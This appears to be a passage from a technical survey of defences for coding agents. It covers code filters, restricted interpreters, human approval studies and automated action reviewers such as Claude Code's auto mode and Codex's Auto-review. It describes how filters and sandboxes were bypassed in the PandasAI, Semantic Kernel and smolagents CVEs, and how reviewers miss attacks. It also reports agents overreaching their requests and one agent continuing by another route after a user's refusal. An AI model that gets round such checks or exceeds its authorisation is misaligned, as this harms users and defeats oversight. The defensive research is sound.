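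Trident completed between 54% and 74% of the ReplanInject tasks under attack, depending on the model, and asked for approval about once per run. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but up to 4.8% succeeded if the user approved everything. The designers chose older models because the newest ones resist the kinds of injection in the benchmark, so these percentages are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how often attacks succeed today.

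The budgets contributed nothing to these results, because the designers set them too high to take effect. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits of the first budget, and even 19 bits can distinguish more than 500,000 possibilities. The protection came from hiding the text, checking the rules and asking the user. Trident did worst on the 18 tasks in which the content decided what actions to take, which is where the objection is strongest. It completed 22% to 41% of attacked runs on these tasks, and most of the attacks that succeeded when the user approved everything were on them.

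Another option is to let the planner read the text and ask the user before it breaks a rule. With approvals, FIDES completed 75.2% of attacked runs on the model Sonnet 4.5, compared with 64.4% for Trident. But in 90% of the runs its planner read free text derived from untrusted data, and after that only the user's review could stop an attack. Trident's designers accept that some requests have no technical solution. If a user says "Do what Jane's email says", no policy can always separate what the user wanted from what an attacker added.

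Most bug reports are less open-ended than that, since the user wants a particular fault repaired. A reader limited to three answers can tell an agent whether a report concerns the parser, which is enough to sort it. It can't explain what goes wrong, so the agent would have to find the fault from the code and the tests.

CapScope would let an agent read the whole report and edit the files within its permissions. In the experiment, a failing test defined each repair, but a stranger's bug report would define it less precisely. If the report pointed to a file outside those permissions, CapScope would block the edit, and a user could approve that one extra permission. But CapScope would not stop the agent if the report led it to make a harmful change to a file it was allowed to edit. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in L3M, whose proofs cover what a tool call can do but not whether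 a patch is correct.

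## Filtering generated code by its text

CapScope can block an agent from running analyse.py, but it can't control what the script does once it allows the run. A harness can also add a review gate, a check that the script must pass before it runs. The simplest gate is a filter, a program that scans the code for forbidden functions, imports or patterns and rejects or rewrites the code if it finds any. A filter takes little compute and works without information about what the agent has read.

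### Four ways to check code

A blocklist specifies what a script may not use, such as functions that delete files or start other programs. A script passes if the filter finds nothing on the list in a form it recognises. The script may still perform a forbidden operation, because the same operation can usually be written in several ways. Zhou and colleagues mention a March 2026 fault in Claude Code that made it check only the first of several joined commands against its blocklist.

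An allowlist rejects code that uses anything not on the list. Vizro, whose AI product writes Python for charts, permits nine packages and a short list of built-in functions, and still advises users to run the code in isolation. An allowlist can establish that a script names only approved packages and functions, but approving a large package means approving everything in it, including functions the list's author has never looked at.

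Static analysis examines how a program's parts fit together without running the program. For instance, it can follow a file name from where the script reads it to where the script uses it. Denning and Denning's result implies that static analysis must reject some harmless programs or accept some harmful ones. Python makes the analysis harder because a script can determine which function to call while it is running.

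A restricted interpreter runs the script and refuses any operation its rules don't allow. It works with the actual values, so it can catch a forbidden call that the script assembles only at runtime. The protection depends on complete rules and a bug-free interpreter.

*CARE* (2026) compares fixed rules with model-based checkers for filtering the shell commands that agents write. The rules took less than 3 milliseconds, but the best set of rules reached an F1 score of only 72.62%. F1 combines the share of dangerous commands that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If those two shares were equal, the filter would miss more than a quarter of the dangerous commands. CARE's own design uses rules for the clear cases and a model only for the doubtful ones.

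### PandasAI from 2023 to 2026

PandasAI is a library that does almost exactly what the analyst wants. It takes a question about a table, uses a language model to turn the question into Python, and runs the code. Its maintainers have tried most kinds of filter.

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* dates the first public report of the danger, by an outside researcher, to 29 April 2023. That August, CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, listed a flaw in versions of the library up to 0.8.0. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-39660* (2023), a crafted request could make the library run any code the attacker wanted. Averlon's *CVE-2023-39661* describes a related flaw in the library's jailbreak check, affecting versions up to 0.9.1.

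The maintainers restricted what generated code could do, but another entry followed in January 2024. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-23752* (2024), in versions up to 1.5.17 an attacker could describe code in English inside a table, and one of the library's features would generate and run it. This case is the closest to the supplier's report because the attacker needed to control only the data, not the question.

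NVIDIA's security testers then came across PandasAI while reviewing one of the company's internal tools. The library checked generated code before running it, but the testers found several ways around the checks. One was to use functions from unapproved libraries that the approved libraries had loaded. NVIDIA reported this on 27 June 2024, and on 16 July the maintainers released changes that stopped the attack NVIDIA had demonstrated. On 25 November, NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that there were still other ways around the checks.

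The flaw received its identifier, CVE-2024-12366, on 11 February 2025. The CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), published that day, covers versions up to 2.4.3 and attributes the flaw to implicit trust in the code the agent generated. The import restrictions, jailbreak protections and allowlists had all failed. In response, the company behind PandasAI added a choice of three security settings, one of which turns protection off, and released a sandbox. It also introduced a model-based checker, which NVIDIA expected attackers to bypass too.

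The sandbox is still optional. PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* describes it as a container without network access that users install separately, and strongly recommends it for untrusted input and for production use. In March 2026, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) recorded another code injection flaw, in versions up to 3.0.0, with no fix listed and no reply from the vendor. The original submission, VulDB's *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)*, attributes the flaw to the maintainers removing the old checks on generated code while moving towards the sandbox, but never turning the sandbox on by default. If that is right, a standard installation of version 3 had neither the checks nor the sandbox. A second flaw published the same day, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4997* (2026), was in the function that checks whether a database query is safe.

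### The case for isolation first

NVIDIA concluded that isolation should be the primary defence and filtering a secondary one. A model's code deserves no more trust than the input that shaped it. A filter checks the code for patterns the filter's author anticipated, so an attacker can keep trying variations until one gets through. A sandbox limits what the code can reach, however it is written. NVIDIA still considers filters useful for stopping opportunistic attacks, but warns that relying on them alone gives a false sense of security.

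In a separate post about coding agents, NVIDIA says that checks inside the application have the same limit as CapScope and cannot monitor what happens once another program takes over.

PandasAI's history supports the argument against filters, because researchers repeatedly found new ways around them after the maintainers blocked earlier ones. It is weaker evidence for sandboxes, because NVIDIA compares filters that failed in practice with a sandbox that works as intended.

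A flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, shows the same weakness in a much smaller piece of code. In Microsoft's (2026) example, a user asks for hotels in a city and the model passes the city's name to a search tool. The framework put that name into a one-line Python expression and ran it, on the assumption that the model's text contained no code. The developers had foreseen the danger and added a validator that parsed the expression, accepted only one type of expression and rejected any that contained a name on a blocklist. The framework then ran the expression without Python's built-in functions.

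Microsoft's researchers still ran a program on the host with a single prompt. The blocklist lacked several dangerous names, and removing the built-in functions made no difference because Python has other ways to perform the same operations. Microsoft calls blocklists in languages like Python "inherently fragile".

Version 1.39.4 fixed the flaw mainly by replacing the blocklist with allowlists. An expression can now use only comparisons, arithmetic, true-or-false logic, fixed values, approved functions and a single variable. The developers could be this strict because a hotel search needs only simple expressions, but the same allowlists would reject almost any version of analyse.py.

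### Languages with fewer operations

The fix suggests a way around NVIDIA's objection, which is to use a language small enough that somebody can examine every operation in it. Nobody can list every harmful Python program. But if no operation in the small language can open a file or contact a server, alone or combined with others, then no program an attacker writes in it can either. *Pel, A Programming Language for Orchestrating AI Agents* (2025) proposes a new language partly because it is so difficult to restrict what a model can do in Python.

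*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes a milder version for an agent that answers questions about medicines. The agent's Python code can't contain "while" loops, class definitions or several other constructs, and it can import only four modules, for mathematics, statistics, text patterns and a common data format. A validator rejected fewer than 1% of the agent's programs, and in those cases the system fell back on a plain search. The restrictions therefore rarely hindered the agent, but the researchers didn't measure how well they would stop an attacker.

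Restricting a large language is also harder than it looks. Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for agents that act by writing code, runs scripts in its own interpreter, which executes one operation at a time and blocks imports by default. Researchers found two ways to escape it in 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes an escape from version 1.14.0 through modules and functions that the interpreter allowed. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) traces the other to incomplete checks on special attributes of Python objects. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* warns that "no solution will be 100% safe".

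Monty, an interpreter from the software company Pydantic, runs a subset of Python that starts with no access to files, the network or the computer's settings. A developer adds each ability by supplying a function. Pydantic's *Monty* gives a startup time of 0.8 milliseconds for a new instance, compared with 195 for a Docker container. Monty's creator wrote that a number of people seemed to have tried and failed to break out, but that "real hardness comes with time and stress". Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* still labels the interpreter experimental.

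Monty will probably never run third-party packages, so analyse.py would fail when it tried to load a plotting library. The developer could instead supply one function that reads the report and another that draws a chart from a list of numbers. The script could call the first, do its arithmetic, and call the second, and nothing in the supplier's report could make it do more than those two functions allow. This would suit the analyst, but a programmer whose agent compiles and tests a large project would need to add so many functions that little of the protection would remain.

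*Quasar* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a language built around the same division. Loops, conditions and calculations are internal code, which cannot affect the outside world. Anything that can affect it is an external call, so the security check only has to cover those calls. Because models haven't been trained on Quasar, they write in a subset of Python, which a compiler translates. Accuracy was close to that of unrestricted Python, at 71.4% compared with 71.8% on questions about images, and 63.4% compared with 64.5% on AgentDojo.

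Separating the calls also lets Quasar ask the user to approve several at once. This reduced interruptions by 26% on average in both tests, and by 97% on 80 research tasks that involved many calls. But the user still has to judge the same number of actions, in longer lists.

### Checking a program before it runs

Type checking, as in ELBA, can establish more than a search for forbidden words can, because it covers a program's effects. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which requires agents to write in a safe subset of the Scala language. To open a file, a program needs an unforgeable capability of the kind Hardy proposed. The compiler records which capabilities each part of the program uses and rejects the program before it runs if any part exceeds its permissions.

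The program receives secret data in a wrapper. It may apply a calculation to the contents only if the compiler can confirm that the calculation uses no capabilities, and therefore can't write to a file or send a message. The result stays wrapped, and if the program prints it, the user sees the contents but the agent sees a row of asterisks.

Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, and no secret appeared in the agent's output with the wrapper in place. The compiler explains only part of this result, since most trials also ended without a leak when the wrapper was absent. In the 120 trials with injections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the wrapper leaked nothing, and MiniMax M2.5 without it leaked in three. The wrapper made the most difference in the other 11 trials, where the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to have authority. Without it, MiniMax leaked in eight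 and Sonnet in two.

The agents coped well with an unfamiliar language. In simulated customer service, they did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better writing Scala than making ordinary tool calls. On 300 real software issues, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

Types can also express rules that a sandbox can't. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that compiles a bibliography and may include only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. A sandbox can control which file the agent writes to, but it can't detect an invented entry. In ELBA, the function that writes to the file accepts only values of a special type, and only the function that fetches from DBLP can produce them. A program that tries to write an invented entry fails the type check. NVIDIA's ranking doesn't apply to rules of this sort, because isolation can't enforce them.

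All of these checks rely on the compiler or interpreter being correct, as the escapes from smolagents showed. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby and colleagues reduce that risk by proving in Lean that their interpreter enforces its rules, so the guarantee covers every agent written in their language. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer proposes that an agent write its whole plan in advance so that software can verify it. In a 2026 talk, *Return of the Theorem*, he argues that a logic solver should have to prove that each action obeys the organisation's formal rules before it goes ahead.

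For coding agents, the larger gap is that much of their work is running other programs. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent starts an external command, Scala's guarantees no longer apply and the only protection left is a list of permitted commands, so they recommend adding a sandbox. They also leave correctness out of scope, so a type checker would accept the supplier's flattering growth formula as well as the correct one.

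## Human approval before code runs

The analyst can judge whether the growth formula in analyse.py is the one she wants, which a type checker can't do. She also knows that she asked only for a chart. Many harnesses use this knowledge by pausing before a risky action and asking the user to approve it. The user is then the review gate, which works only if the approval prompt includes enough information and she reads it.

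### What the user approves

The agent has to save analyse.py before running it, and a harness can ask for approval at each step. The prompt to save the file normally shows the script's text, while the prompt to run it shows a short command containing the file's name. An analyst can therefore approve the command without having read the code it runs. Some harnesses don't give her a prompt that shows the script. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor all let agents change project files without asking.

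Reading the command more carefully doesn't help if the danger is in the files it uses. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a build command that would show the user the same approval prompt in two project folders. In the first folder, the command deletes only files that the next build will recreate. In the second, it deletes the source code and the project's history, because that project's build file defines the command differently.

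A harness can ask for approval of a command, a file change, a plan or the observed effects of a trial run. For analyse.py, these would give the analyst very different information:

| She approves | She can see | She can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A command | The script's name and the program that will run it | What the script will do |
| A file change | The script's text | What the libraries it loads will do, or whether the agent will edit it again before running it |
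| A plan | The intended steps | The code, which doesn't exist yet |
| An observed effect | Which files a trial run changed and what it tried to contact | Whether the next run will do the same, or whether the calculation is right |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and finds that plans and displays of file changes are the most informative. But most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative design.

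Similar problems are well known from older software. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Agents add a difficulty of their own, according to the paper, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

Zhong and colleagues also studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for the user to make a decision. People choose which mishaps to report, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

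### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the most detailed usage figures and reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% deserved refusal.

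However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex. That is plausible, but users may well reject a safe plan because they disagree with how it would do the work. The 39% suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice an attack. A plan to read the report, write a script and draw a chart would look the same whether the script was harmless or harmful.

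Many commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. About half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. Anthropic reports that 43% had a rule allowing any script in some language, such as Python, and another 5% allowed every shell command. It is not entirely clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If the analyst had such a rule for Python, analyse.py would run without a prompt whatever it contained.

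People also hand over more control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting is a reasonable way to correct an agent that has misunderstood a long task, but it offers little protection against a script that can copy a file to a stranger's server in under a second.

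### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic also tested what people do when a permission prompt is dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place, on the same commands.

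The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89.0%). The reviewer blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

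So 110 dangerous commands, about one in ten, got past both. One might hope that a person would catch what a model misses, since the two make different kinds of mistake. If their errors had been independent, people would have caught the same share of the reviewer's misses as of all the commands:

116 × 143 / 1,053 ≈ 16

People caught 6 of the commands that the reviewer missed. These commands were also harder than average for people to catch, perhaps because they looked more ordinary. Adding a person's refusals to the reviewer's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

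The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to a question they have answered many times. Some of the drop may instead occur because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because even early in a session the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

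The 13.6% may not apply directly to developers at work. The testers were in an artificial environment and the code wasn't theirs, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A developer whose own files are at risk might take more care. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results while making that product the default. It didn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions, and a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more of everything.

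None of this is likely to reverse a result as lopsided as 800 to 6. Commenting on the study, Willison agreed that the automated reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The people in the two groups may have been doing different work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

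People did much better in an independent experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading her bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

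Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. There were only 18 prompts, and participants should have refused more than a third, so they had reason to stay alert. A developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a dangerous one. Still, the result suggests people can make useful decisions about actions they understand.

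### What developers say they do

In surveys, developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's experiment suggests, as one would expect when people report their own habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, he wouldn't read anything and would ship the code once it worked.

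Most of them also said they adjust their care to the risk. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If that is accurate, they could approve most routine commands and still pay close attention to the few risky ones.

The survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues casts doubt on this. Its respondents included 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for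 how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could lead people both to hear of more incidents and to approve more freely.

In the same survey, about half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them. Of these, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer might therefore read every line that the agent wants to add to a project but approve the command that runs a temporary script without close review, although the script has the same access to her files as the project's code.

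In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in each file, were less likely to give careless approval to four types of sensitive action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. This is only a correlation, so those developers may already have been more careful.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but continued by another route, and he couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Agents look for alternatives by design, and a user who refuses access to one file is often happy for the agent to finish without it. The researchers suggest that harnesses let users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach.

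### Reviewing changes before they are merged

On shared projects, a second check usually comes when someone reviews a pull request before merging it into the main code. This reviewer can see the whole change and isn't holding up an agent. But by then the agent has often already run the code on its user's computer, so the review can protect colleagues and customers but not that computer. A throwaway script such as analyse.py might never be part of a pull request.

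Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the reviewers' earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The study had no measure of code quality, so it can't rule out that the agents were writing better code by the end, which would justify some of the change.

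*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of agents' pull requests had become more common. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. This is compatible with the previous finding, which concerns how much reviewers said rather than whether anyone reviewed the change. The paper also found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer running the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer running the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

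Reviewers seem warier of agents when the subject is security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that projects merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests, compared with 79.2% of those written by people. For other changes, the gap was only 6.2 percentage points. The study interprets the wider gap as a sign of closer scrutiny, but lower-quality security work by the agents could also explain it.

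A recorded approval may not represent a person's decision. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of the London startup where he is technical lead. Excluding merges by automated update tools, all 263 merges into the main code from 3 October 2026 had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them, the only approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on his decision and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent, and nobody had recorded which.

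The startup's two engineers said their reviews had helped when they tested a change against something outside the diff. The analyst could do the same by comparing the growth figure in her chart with the supplier's earlier reports. Reading only the script might not be enough, since a formula that leaves out a discontinued product can look sensible.

### Fewer prompts and better ones

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It acknowledged in an earlier post that switching to the automated reviewer is arguably worse for someone who approves every action carefully. Most proposals for keeping people that careful involve asking for their approval less often or giving them more information.

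Systems can ask for approval less often. Anthropic reported that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when commands inside a sandbox could run without approval, and FLOWSH needed only about one approval per office task. But Yan's experiment casts doubt on whether fewer prompts are enough. A second group of participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, but the results don't suggest that fewer prompts made people stricter.

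To give people more information, an approval system would have to base its requests on what the code does. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and asks about sensitive files only when a program tries to open one. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user had not yet accepted the changes and could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, with fewer interruptions.

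Caper, the system described in *Shall We Approve?*, shows how much a report of a command's effects can matter to an approver, although its approver is a model. It runs each command in a sandbox without network access and reports the effects before they become permanent. The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroyed files, each paired with a harmless task that used the same request and command. When the approver saw the whole conversation but not the effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless ones. With a report of the effects, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%.

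A weaker model benefited less. The report cut the model's false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. If people respond in the same way, better prompts would prevent many needless refusals but would not make an inattentive person safe. Nobody has run Anthropic's experiment with prompts of this kind.

The approval prompt also has to be accurate. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes binding each approval to a specific effect and generating the prompt from that effect, so that the agent's description can't mislead the user. In its tests, again with models as approvers, agents' justifications made approval more likely, but generating the prompt from the effect largely removed this influence.

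A trial run can miss harmful behaviour, because a script may behave differently the next time, or detect the sandbox and wait until it runs elsewhere. For analyse.py, the trial report would show whether the script also opened the analyst's passwords, but not whether its growth formula was misleading.

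## Automated reviewers that approve or block actions

The automated reviewer that outperformed people in Anthropic's experiment is part of a Claude Code setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the setting as a research preview for Team customers. By November 2026, it was the default for new terminal sessions on every plan. OpenAI has added a similar reviewer, Auto-review, to Codex. Unlike a filter, both reviewers consider whether the user has authorised an action as well as how dangerous it is.

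### Auto mode step by step

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve, misjudge what an action will affect, follow an injected instruction, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly for the first two, because it had real examples of them from its own testing, but the reviewer is supposed to block a dangerous action whatever the cause.

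If the analyst uses auto mode to make her chart, it works like this:

1. The agent opens the supplier's report. Before the text enters the context, a detector on Anthropic's servers scans it for attempts to take over the agent. If the text looks suspicious, the detector adds a warning to distrust it and keep to the user's request. It doesn't remove the text.
2. The agent asks to save analyse.py in the project folder. Claude Code allows this without review, as it does for most edits inside the project and most actions that only read.
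3. The agent asks to run analyse.py. This request goes to the reviewer, as do most other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first filter answers only "block" or "allow", without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "allow", the script runs.
4. If the first filter answers "block", the model considers the same material again and reasons through it before making a final decision.
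5. If the final decision is to block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the analyst.

Two stages reduce computation because most actions pass the first filter and the model reasons only about the rest. If the reviewer returns no decision, Claude Code blocks the action.

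A user's permission rules normally take effect before the reviewer sees an action, but auto mode suspends the broadest ones. If the analyst had allowed every Python script to run without approval, analyse.py would still go to the reviewer.

The reviewer works from a list of prohibited actions, a list of exceptions, and rules for interpreting what the user has authorised. The prohibitions cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running code from untrusted sources, and bypassing checks on shared systems. One exception lets the agent install packages that the project's files already declare. The reviewer treats anything the agent decides by itself as unauthorised, so a request to clean up old branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch that the agent chose.

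According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and her approval normally covers only that action. By August 2026, Anthropic had also put leaks of code or secrets in a category that the reviewer should never approve. A user who wants to send such data must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything. The reviewer looks for these limits in the conversation each time it reviews an action, so a limit can be lost when the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

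### What the reviewer can see

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the results of the tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user has already approved something. It withholds the results because they can contain injected text, so the reviewer never sees the supplier's report.

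This design avoids the problem of tracking taint because the reviewer only has to check whether the action fits the analyst's request, not whether the report influenced the agent. If the report led the agent to send her passwords to a website, the reviewer could block that because drawing a chart doesn't require sending passwords. But it would have no such reason to block the supplier's flattering growth formula, which fits the task.

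When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read and contained the agent's own account of events. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

Withholding results also makes some actions harder for the reviewer to judge. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts that the harness collects itself, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether a repository is public.

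The reviewer now also reads CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's version of AGENTS.md, so some untrusted text can still reach the reviewer on a shared project.

The reviewer's instructions are to judge what an action will do, however harmless the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should judge the script. It can do this for analyse.py because the tool call that saved the file contains the script's full text.

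However, this works only for code that the agent wrote in the same conversation. If analyse.py imports a helper module written last week, the reviewer doesn't have the module's text, even if the agent has just read it, because the reviewer doesn't receive tool results.

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on their 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroys files, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model in place of Claude. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a tool from the project folder. The reviewer approved the deployment, but the tool also overwrote a source file. When the researchers replaced the reviewer with Caper, which reports what a command did in a trial run, harm fell to 6.9% with the same agent and reviewing model.

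In a feature called Code Mode, Claude can write programs that make tool calls themselves. Auto mode's reviewer checks such a program once before it runs and doesn't check the individual calls.

Delegation needs extra checks because a subagent's instructions come from another agent but would look like a user's request to the reviewer. The reviewer checks the task before the subagent starts, then each action it takes, and finally the full record of the subagent's actions. If the final check finds a problem, the delegating agent still receives the subagent's report, but with a warning attached.

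Edits inside the project skip review so that routine coding stays fast. Anthropic reasons that version control lets users inspect the changes afterwards. Changes to some files still go to the reviewer, even if the user has a rule allowing them.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies mainly on its sandbox to restrict what the agent can do. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox, for instance to contact a website or change a file outside the permitted folders. Codex would normally run analyse.py inside the sandbox without review. If the script needed a plotting library from the internet, the agent would have to ask for network access, and that request would go to the reviewer.

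OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as another Codex agent with a narrower job. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages, and the relevant tool calls with their results. It can also make read-only lookups, though it rarely does. Only the main agent's hidden reasoning is withheld. The reviewer can therefore check what the main agent learned about a file or job before acting on it, but injected text and the main agent's own justifications can also reach the reviewer.

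In an account of how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI says the reviewer can approve an action if the risk is low, or if the risk is high but the user has given enough authorisation. After a denial, the agent has to find a substantially safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

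Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so a person had to step in three times instead of 720.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of injection attacks meant to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. It also denied 0.9% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, although their approval is weak evidence that a request was harmless. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the company doesn't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees.

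### Anthropic's March 2026 error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the reviewer in its auto mode. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged later. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

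Suppose an agent asks to take 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. With the 0.4% and 17% rates:

- Harmless actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40
- Dangerous actions blocked: 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8
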